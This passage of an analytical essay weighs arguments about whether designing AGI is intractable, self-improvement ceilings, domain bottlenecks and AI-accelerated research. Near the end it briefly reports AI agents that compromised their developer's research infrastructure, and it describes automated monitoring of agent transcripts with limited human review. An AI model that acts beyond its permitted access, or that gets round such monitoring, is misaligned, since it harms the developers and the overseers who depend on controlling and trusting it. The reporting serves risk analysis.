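Some differences between scores are noise. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard because it was unclear which differences in rank reflected ability and which came from how the tests were run. Percentages from different tests also have no common unit, so a rise from 20 to 30 per cent on office tasks may take more or less progress than a rise from 80 to 90 per cent in mathematics.

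A fairer comparison would draw tasks at random from a list of the work people do. The sample would have to include nursing shifts, negotiations and building repairs, as well as decisions whose quality becomes clear only after several years. Scoring these tasks would be slow and expensive, which is largely why existing benchmarks contain so few of them.

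## Is designing a general intelligence itself an intractable search?

AI developers are also searching, for one of the very few possible programs that work. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) programs that are 1,000 bits long, which is only the length of 125 characters of text. So even if an AGI would run quickly on an ordinary computer, finding it might take far too long.

The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* argues that there is a significant probability that designing a general intelligence is intractable. It accepts that a general intelligence can be efficient, since human brains are, but claims that nobody can feasibly produce one from scratch.

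### A search among programs

The post starts from analogies with NP-complete problems. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would be a "magic wand" that could solve every problem in NP quickly, and the author suspects that mathematics rules out magic wands in general. An AGI looks like another magic wand, because people could give it all their other problems.

Another analogy is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data. If each program is limited to T steps, the method takes on the order of T·2ᵀ steps. Under certain assumptions, a computer that could instantly solve NP-complete problems would make this time-limited method feasible.

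The post then imagines a measure that gives every program a score for intelligence. Designing an AGI means finding a program with a high score, and the author conjectures that the cost of this grows exponentially with the program's length. The proposed reason is that intelligent programs have a high Levin-Kolmogorov complexity. For a program x, this is the smallest value of

L(p) + log₂ T(p)

over all programs p that print x, where L(p) is the length of p in bits and T(p) is its running time. Levin search needs up to about 2 to the power of this number of steps to produce x, so each further bit doubles the time.

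These are suggestions, not proofs. The analogies fit universal intelligence much better than AGI, because AGI doesn't have to solve every problem in NP or predict data without any prior assumptions.

### Objections from the comments

A commenter pointed out that a problem can be NP-complete and still be easy at every size that matters. The author agreed that the resources needed to design an intelligence might grow exponentially with its level but still be manageable at the human level. This is a large concession, because the conjecture implies nothing definite about AGI without an estimate of where human intelligence falls on that curve.

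The same commenter asked why the argument would not also rule out programs that play chess or recognise objects, which already exist. The author replied that these programs are narrow, while people find patterns and solve problems in a very wide variety of domains. That explains why AGI might be harder to build than a chess program, but not why building it should be intractable.

Another objection was that complexity differs from difficulty. Random strings have the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity, yet they are easy to produce. The author answered that the post referred to Levin-Kolmogorov complexity, which also counts running time. But a random string scores high on that measure too. Anyone can toss a coin 1,000 times in an hour and almost certainly get a string with a complexity of nearly 1,000 bits, even though finding that particular string again by blind search would be practically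 impossible.

Levin-Kolmogorov complexity also assumes that the searcher starts with nothing, but training data can supply much of a program's complexity, as it could for Legg's predictors.

Some researchers doubt that the essential program is long. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core and cites the brain as proof that such a core can exist. The brain proves that some adequate design exists, but that doesn't settle how long the shortest one is.

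### Naam's arithmetic

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Ramez Naam discusses an AI that designs its own successors. His argument assumes that people have already built the first one, which he thinks is possible. He compares designing a mind with simulating molecules, where even the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to the square of the system's size.

In the first version of his essay, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, he imagined an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. He wrote that if the difficulty of a design grows with the square of its intelligence, this AI could design only one that is 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. If the team's capability is 1, the AI's is 2, and it does twice as much design work. That is enough for a successor of capability √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70 per cent of 2.

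There is a mistake in this. By the same rule, a team of capability 1 could design only an AI of capability 1, but the example says that it built one of capability 2. Naam's updated essay gives different figures, which follow if the rule starts from what the team achieved. A designer of capability c can then produce a successor of capability

2√c.

The AI of capability 2 designs one of capability 2.83, about 40 per cent better. That one designs an AI of capability 3.36, a further 19 per cent better. The gains keep shrinking, and capability never passes 4, twice that of the first AI.

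This result depends on the square law and three other assumptions: every generation has the same time and computers, designs its successor from scratch, and learns nothing that makes later designs easier. The table shows what happens to the first AI's successors when these assumptions change.

| Assumptions | First AI | Second | Third | Fourth | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naam's first version | 2 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.09 | Falls to 1 |
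| Naam's updated version | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | Levels off at 4 |
| Each AI improves the previous design | 2 | 3.46 | 5.09 | 6.80 | Gains about 2 each time |
| From scratch, but resources double each generation | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Doubles each time |

Branwen objected to the 70 per cent figure, arguing that an AI could copy itself, so its successor need never be worse. The third row is based on a slightly stronger assumption, that an AI which inherits a design of capability c only has to do the work of improving it. Reaching capability d then takes d² − c² units of work instead of d². This removes the ceiling, even with fixed resources, but progress does not speed up.

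In the last row, the second AI gets twice the resources that Naam's model allows, the third gets four times as many, and so on. Reducing the resources needed for each design would have the same effect. If what each generation learned halved the resources needed to design the next, capability would double every time on the original computers. The resources needed could also grow, if researchers make the easy discoveries first and each new idea takes more work than the last.

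Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, argued that computing resources will keep growing. He calculated that if computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers will need about 100 after ten years and one after twenty. In Naam's updated model, the ceiling is proportional to the available resources, so a hundredfold increase raises it from 4 to 400.

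Hertling nevertheless agreed with Naam that there would be no sudden leap. An AI that occupied all 10,000 computers would have to test its ideas one at a time. With 1,000 ideas and 12 hours of training and testing for each, a single round of improvements would take 1.4 years.

The square law is only an analogy, and the outcome is very sensitive to the exponent. If difficulty grew as capability to the power 1.1 instead of 2, the ceiling in the updated model would be 2,048. Naam is right that, under his assumptions, only linear or nearly linear difficulty gives unlimited acceleration, but a ceiling a thousand times above the starting point would do little to reassure people who fear superhuman AI.

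Naam's best real example also fits the lower rows better than the upper ones. Intel's engineers have long used better chips to design better chips, and he observes that the time between doublings of chip performance stayed roughly constant. This counts against a runaway process, but performance also didn't level off after one doubling, as it would have if Intel had designed every chip from scratch with a fixed budget.

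More recently, Naam estimated from data on AI research that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*). An estimate like this is a better basis for a forecast than an exponent taken from chemistry.

### Does evolution show that it can be done?

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it. Hertling and many others take this as encouragement, because engineers can plan ahead and natural selection can't.

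Unlike a blind search, though, natural selection can build on partial successes. Suppose 100 switches control a lamp that lights only when all of them are in the right position. Guessing the combination could take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. If the lamp instead gets a little brighter with each correct switch, someone can try the switches one by one and finish in about 100 attempts. Evolution can build very complicated things this way, as long as the intermediate stages help the animal survive and reproduce.

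*Computation complexity of AGI design* proposes that at least one part of human intelligence had no such intermediate stages. The post divides the mind into an "easy" module, which natural selection could improve gradually, and a "hard" module, which contains most of the complexity and appeared by sheer luck, perhaps in an ancestor resembling a chimpanzee. Selection then quickly adapted the easy module to work with the hard one. The lucky step would happen on very few planets, but in an infinite universe it would happen on some, and only those planets would have beings intelligent enough to ask about it.

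This would make human intelligence useless as evidence that AGI is easy to design. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found that whether it does depends partly on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose intelligent life arises on either one in a thousand suitable planets or one in 10¹⁸, and the universe is large enough to contain observers in both cases.

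Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who exist. Every observer finds that evolution succeeded on their own planet, however rare such success is, so this finding favours neither hypothesis. Under the rival self-indication assumption, a hypothesis becomes more credible in proportion to the number of observers it implies. If every inhabited planet has the same population, our existence then favours the easy hypothesis by a factor of 10¹⁵. Many philosophers distrust this assumption because it would let them confidently prefer a theory with more observers before looking at any other evidence.

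Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence that the selection effect does not distort so badly. Our own lineage had to become intelligent for us to be here, but that requirement does not apply to octopuses, crows and dolphins, which developed fairly sophisticated abilities separately from our ancestors. This suggests that much of the route to intelligence did not require extraordinary luck. However, none of these animals reached human intelligence, and all of them inherited nerve cells from early animals, so there could still be a very unlikely step either in the evolution leading up to nerve cells or between these animals' abilities and ours.

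The timing of evolution provides another clue. If an event would normally take far longer than the time available but happens in time anyway, it is about equally likely to have happened at any point in that period, so it would be suspicious if it came almost immediately after everything else was ready. The post's best candidate for a late precondition is the hand, which it dates to 100 million years ago, and it puts the disappearance of trees about 600 million years in the future. That gives a window of 700 million years, and the chance that the lucky step would fall in the first 100 million is one in seven, which is too high to rule out the theory but doesn't support it either. The author later called the post's treatment of these selection effects unforgivably oversimplified.

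Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection-effect objection can be answered wholly or partly, depending on how the philosophical dispute is resolved, but that the argument from evolution faces other challenges. One is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years and tested vast numbers of animals at once, so its success doesn't show that a company could carry out a search that large.

Even if human intelligence was a fluke, engineers would not have to repeat the fluke, because they can study the brain it produced. The post recommends copying the hard module from the brain and improving the easy one. Naam describes how the copying might begin, with a machine that cuts preserved brain tissue into slices 30 nanometres thick and photographs them with an electron microscope in enough detail to trace individual connections between neurons. He believes that a copied brain could run on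 a computer, but warns that early copies may leave out something important, such as the glial cells that surround neurons and contribute to thinking.

### What training neural networks shows

Most developers now use gradient descent, which takes less computation. A neural network has a fixed structure and many adjustable values, called parameters. The developer starts with random values, measures the network's errors on some examples, and calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would make the errors larger or smaller. A program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the errors, and the process repeats. This resembles the lamp that brightens gradually, except that one calculation gives the direction for all the switches at once. That calculation takes only a few times as long as running the network.

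Training a neural network is intractable in the worst case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three neurons can classify a given set of examples without error. Branwen lists training deep networks among the tasks that supposedly limit AI, yet developers routinely train networks with billions of parameters.

Part of the explanation is that the networks people train don't have to be tiny. With enough neurons, a network can memorise any set of examples that doesn't contradict itself, so the question Blum and Rivest proved hard becomes trivial. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues showed in 2017 that gradient descent can find such solutions in practice. They gave photographs random labels, and standard image networks still learned to reproduce the labels perfectly. Predicting the labels of new photographs also requires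 learnable patterns, like those Goldblum and colleagues found in real data.

The results of training are some evidence against the hypothesis of a hard module. In the discussion of the post, its author gave proving theorems as an example of the creative work at which narrow AI fails, and argued that there is no practical way to invent the brain's heuristics without copying them. Trained networks now do a great deal of mathematics. Naam mentions that OpenAI has reported an AI-generated proof that settles the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Even without that claim, the networks' scores on difficult mathematics problems are hard to reconcile with the post author's expectations.

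A defender could reply that these networks did copy the brain, because they learned from text that people wrote. This may well be true, but it makes AGI easier to reach, because existing text would contain some of the information that evolution took so long to produce, and nobody would need to dissect a brain to get it.

### Finding a good design or the best one

The post describes AGI design as an optimisation problem. Finding the best program of a given length could easily be intractable, but AGI only requires one that is good enough. If a fraction f of the candidates are good enough, blind search needs about 1/f attempts on average, however long the programs are.

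The author admitted that AGI does not require the best program. When a commenter added that many NP-hard problems have good approximate solutions, the author mostly agreed but said a proof of hardness would still be some evidence that designing AGI is infeasible. That is reasonable, since good approximations are sometimes NP-hard to find too.

Nobody knows f for human-level programs. It is probably so small that random guessing would be hopeless, so the difficulty of the search depends on whether less capable programs lead towards more capable ones. They evidently do up to the level of today's systems, because developers reached that level by adjusting networks that began with random values. Gradient descent could still stall below human level in some domains, and developers would then have to find a different structure, better data or another training method. They do this part of the search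 themselves, usually by changing designs that already work.

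## Does the hardest domain set the date of general intelligence?

Step 6 of the argument is that the slowest domain sets the pace. If AGI needs n domains and separate teams work on all of them at once, it arrives after

max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

years, where each T is the time that one domain takes. A system that writes software and proves theorems but can't run a hospital ward is not an AGI, however early it learned the rest. Critics question whether AGI needs every domain, and whether the dates are independent of one another.

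### Waiting for the last of ten domains

A made-up example shows how much these two assumptions matter. Suppose there are ten domains, and the time each one takes follows an exponential distribution with a mean of five years. The chance of solving any given unsolved domain in the coming year is then about 18 per cent, however long people have been trying. Suppose also that success in one domain doesn't help with the others.

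While k domains remain, the average wait for the next success is 5/k years. The first success takes about six months on average, and the last takes five years by itself. The average total is

5 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 14.6 years.

| What AGI requires | Average time |
|---|---|
| All ten domains, each with its own method | 14.6 years |
| Any nine of them | 9.6 years |
| Any eight of them | 7.1 years |
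| All ten, with half the work shared | 9.8 years |
| All ten, with a single method for all of them | 5 years |

In the fourth row, researchers need 2.5 years on average to find a shared method, and each domain then takes another 2.5 years on average.

A typical domain takes five years in every row. In the first case, a forecast of AGI based on a typical domain would be almost ten years too early. Each domain has a 63 per cent chance of success within five years, but the chance that all ten succeed in that time is about 1 per cent. If AGI doesn't require the last domain, it arrives five years earlier.

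The average time to reach AGI rises slowly with the number of domains. A hundred domains would take 26 years on average and a thousand would take 37, whereas a single team that worked through a thousand in turn would need 5,000 years. But real domains aren't equally hard, and one with a mean of 50 years would push the average time to finish them all past 50 years. The spread of the dates matters too, because AGI would take only five years if every domain took exactly five.

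Benchmark scores tend to rise together, which suggests that real domains are not fully independent, but this correlation does not show how much of the remaining work the domains share.

### Research problems instead of professions

Some sceptics apply the same reasoning to unsolved research problems. On one such list, AGI has to wait for six of them:

- **Hierarchical planning:** breaking a task such as making a sandwich into smaller tasks, which have parts of their own.
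- **Continual learning:** learning all the time, instead of stopping when training ends.
- **Learning from video:** predicting what happens next without trying to predict every pixel, which leads to a combinatorial explosion.
- **Data efficiency:** learning from a few examples, as people often do.
- **Generalisation:** coping with situations unlike those in the training data.
- **Reliability:** getting things right almost every time, as a driver must.

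Simple arithmetic supports the last item. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step task without error only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

These problems differ from contract law or protein folding because each affects many domains. A system that could learn from a few examples would need less data for law, medicine and car repair. The list therefore supports step 6 but counts against step 3, because it implies that a handful of general advances could enable AI to handle most of the remaining domains.

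AGI may also not need a full solution to each problem. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, although their software learned from far more driving than any human learner gets. But the company limits where the cars drive and has staff who can help them remotely, so this extra training has not produced a driver that can go anywhere. The rise in language models' scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also makes it hard to believe that they have made no progress on generalisation, though some sceptics have claimed they made none on any of the six problems.

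### Amdahl's law

A similar limit applies to the speed of work. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If 90 per cent of the work becomes 100 times faster, the whole job takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, so it is about 9.2 times faster. Even if that 90 per cent took no time, the whole job would be only 10 times faster.

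*Why AI may not foom*, a forum post from the early 2010s, applied this law to an AI that improves itself ("foom" is slang for a sudden explosion of intelligence). The post started with the example of a programmer, who has to choose a feature, remember how the code works, compare ways of adding the feature, write it, test it and find the bugs. If looking through the code takes 5 per cent of the programmer's time, a tool that made this instant would make the programmer only about 5 per cent faster. The post argued that if intelligence also depends on many modules, each doing a similar share of the work, upgrading one of them does little for the whole, and a few modules that are hard to improve would be enough to hold the system back.

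The author also drew on the economist Robin Hanson, who expected few big insights into intelligence and thought progress came from getting many details right. On this view, improvements might not carry over from one AI design to another. In this version of inhomogeneity, AI designs as well as domains would differ too much to share methods.

AI companies have since run into Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review of that code became a new bottleneck. The company warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic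 expects the true gain was somewhat smaller. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold gain would require AI to speed up at least three-quarters of their work, because leaving a quarter unchanged limits the gain to fourfold, however fast the rest becomes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly predicts that, as automation proceeds, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Computing power may matter more too.

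### Weak links and substitutes

Amdahl's formula assumes that a job always needs the same mix of tasks. Economists use a more general formula, which allows people to replace a scarce input with a plentiful one. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ that matter equally, output Y satisfies

Yʳ = ½x₁ʳ + ½x₂ʳ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1, and AI then raises the first to 100 while the second stays at 1.

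| Can the plentiful input replace the scarce one? | σ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 1 |
| With difficulty | 0.5 | 1.98 |
| Fairly well | 1 | 10 |
| Easily | 2 | 30.25 |
| Perfectly | Infinite | 50.5 |

The second row gives the same result as Amdahl's law when AI speeds up half the work. If σ is below 1, the scarce input is a weak link that limits output however plentiful the other input becomes, but there is no limit once σ is 1 or more.

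In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a model of this kind to study AI and economic growth. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the automated ones become cheap and account for a shrinking share of total spending, while the tasks that machines can't do account for a growing share and hold back growth. But the three economists also derived conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Cunningham and colleagues think that Charles Jones's 2026 review of the subject largely neglects the possibility that AI might improve at AI research without improving much at other valuable work.

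The first row of the table corresponds to the usual definition of AGI, because skill in one domain, such as mathematics, cannot make up for the lack of another. Real economies usually allow more substitution between skills, so one hard domain could delay AGI for decades while AI transformed most other kinds of work.

### Getting around a bottleneck

The scarcer an input becomes, the more people also gain from using less of it or replacing it, as they replaced whale oil with mineral oil. *Why AI may not foom* supposes that intelligence consists of very different processes. Commenters observed that the economy does too, and yet it has doubled in size repeatedly.

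The post's own example of compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, shows how this works in software. The author cited an estimate that about three decades of compiler research had made typical programs only 3.3 to 8.1 times faster, and suggested that progress was slow because a compiler has to handle such varied programs. A commenter replied that the estimate only measures how much faster the same old programs run. Someone who writes a new program for the same problem can also choose a better algorithm, and in simulations of magnetised fluids the improvement was closer to a thousandfold.

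OpenAI gave a recent example. In August 2026, it restricted its model Astra to more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent the following week. But OpenAI reports that researchers moved work to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall, so the total hardly changed.

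Replacing a hard problem with an easier one can remove an obstacle within a domain, but the definition of AGI still includes that domain. For example, barcodes on a warehouse floor solve the owner's problem, but they don't help someone who wants a robot that can work in any building.

### Can AI do the separate work itself?

A stronger reply to step 6 is that AI systems may do the domain-by-domain work. Suppose that in the example with ten independent domains, AI makes the remaining work five times faster once any five domains are finished. The first five still take 3.2 years on average, but the other five take 2.3 years instead of 11.4. The total falls from 14.6 years to 5.5, even though the methods differ from one another as much as before.

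Hanson's view of progress can even support this reply. Anthropic agrees that AI research seldom depends on sudden insights. Between the rare big ideas, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. The company says its Claude models are now very good at this kind of work. If progress consists of many small improvements, a system that can make them with few resources may not need big ideas.

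In April 2026 the company described an AI safety experiment that tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

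Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had made a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researchers' choice 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. These figures favour the models, because Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice was poor. In another 127 moments, when the human choice was already good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

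Anthropic introduced its broadest measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

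Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none of the work the company measured had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company worked this out from internal records such as Slack messages. The company was assessing its own product, and outsiders have not yet been able to check the assessment.

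Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show how much faster research has become. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI presumably speeds up much of the rest as well, but the index does not measure by how much. Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

OpenAI's figures are similar. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. But high-level planning made up only a tiny part of their output, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents have removed some bottlenecks, however. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but OpenAI says attendance fell during 2026 and one team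 stopped holding them.

Both companies have measured how much AI helps with AI research, which mostly takes place on computers and gives fairly quick results. The reply to step 6 depends on AI speeding up work on the slowest domains. AI research agents could help a great deal if a domain is slow because researchers lack ideas or software, but they will help less if it is slow because a drug trial takes five years.

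### Is the feedback strong enough?

If better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, progress might accelerate without more people or computers. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this feedback would have to be for that to happen. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiplied three quantities.

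1. **Research effort to algorithms.** Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given level. It has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that 1 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1 per cent more efficient, so this factor is 1.
2. **Algorithms to capability.** This factor is about 6.5. In practice, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven ECI points.
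3. **Capability to research effort.** This is the increase in effective research effort from one more ECI point, and it is the hardest to measure.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. For that to happen, the third factor has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each new ECI point must make research about 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers little or no advantage at the start and used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

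At that rate, an extra ECI point eventually leads to about 0.56 of another point, which leads to about 0.32 of a point, and so on, until the effect dies out at a total of about 2.3 points. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make researchers roughly ten times as productive.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think that a fourfold gain is very likely too high. METR (2026) similarly considered an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report weak evidence, because of the small sample and the way the company framed the questions. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and recent models probably help more per point than earlier ones did. If the last eight points had tripled productivity, the recent figure would be nearly 15 per cent, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do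 not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Their model also shows how an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose that training needs two procedures whose computing costs add up, and that AI helps to improve only one of them. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two procedures, overall efficiency A satisfies

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, A is 1. Raising A₂ a hundredfold, to 200, raises A only to 1.98. A further 1 per cent improvement in A₂ then raises A by about 0.01 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. A procedure can also be close to its natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

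They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. AI might improve quickly at programming, mathematics and improving algorithms, where computers can check the results, but slowly in messier fields. This would partly vindicate step 6, because feedback in AI research would not by itself speed up progress in the slowest domains.

The basic condition assumes a fixed supply of computing power and data. If AI also earns money that pays for more of both, the feedback becomes stronger. Even domains that contribute nothing directly to AI research could then help speed it up, as long as customers pay for the work.

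### What happens after the last domain?

A late AGI would probably be very good at most things from the start. In the example with ten independent domains, AI masters the first after about six months and the last after 14.6 years. Developers therefore have about 14 years to keep improving the system in the first domain. Unless its performance there reaches a ceiling, it will be far better than people in that domain by the time it qualifies as an AGI. So step 6 doesn't imply a long period in which AI is roughly equal to people in everything.

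Progress after the first AGI depends on what is still scarce. *Why AI may not foom* imagines that researchers build an AGI in 2080, after 80 years of work, and that it does research as fast as all the world's AI researchers combined. It would then add one year of progress to the existing 80, an increase of 1.25 per cent a year. At that rate, the quality of its software would double in about 55 years (the published figure is 58).

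A commenter objected that this result depends entirely on when serious research is taken to have begun. If it began in 2060, the same AGI would improve by 5 per cent a year and double in about 14 years. The calculation also assumes no increase in computing power, and the author thought an AI with twice the hardware would improve itself twice as fast.

A better approach, from the post, is to sort the possible improvements from best value to worst and divide them into groups that each double the software's quality. If each group takes twice as much work as the one before, every doubling takes the same time, because the AI is also twice as capable. Progress slows if the work more than doubles, as in Naam's square law, and accelerates if it less than doubles. Nobody knows how difficult the later groups are.

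Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion, as Cunningham and colleagues also stress. Other limits would remain outside the laboratory. According to Anthropic, for example, no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use without waiting that long, or move an election to before the date a constitution sets.

### Danger before full generality

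A system does not need every human skill to do great harm. Suppose an AI becomes dangerous once it masters any three of the ten domains. In the example, it reaches that point after 1.7 years on average, almost 13 years before AGI. If it needs three particular domains, the average is 9.2 years. People can shorten the wait by doing whatever the AI can't, as they do in ordinary work.

Bottlenecks can also hold back harmful projects. If a terrorist group has an AI that designs pathogens but nobody who can work in a laboratory, the lack of laboratory skill limits what it can do. This is a good reason to protect the steps that remain difficult, but a bottleneck that stops one attack may not stop others, because different attacks need different skills.

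AI agents can be unsafe to leave unsupervised even when they are weak at planning research. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. The agents belonged to a generation of systems that still needed human help with over half of the longer tasks they completed.

AI research is a domain where partial automation could be dangerous. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report discussed automating the company's research, and METR objected that the company's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Cunningham and colleagues add that a sudden increase in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

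Some of the remaining bottlenecks are also safeguards. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj reports that monitoring software flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people. Human judgement is the bottleneck in this process, and a company in a hurry has a reason to use less of it.

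Defenders can face a slow step that attackers avoid. In the first weeks of a project to find security holes in important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious ones. According to Anthropic, the bottleneck in cyber defence then moved from finding holes to repairing them. Defenders have to repair every hole that matters, while an attacker may need only one unrepaired hole.
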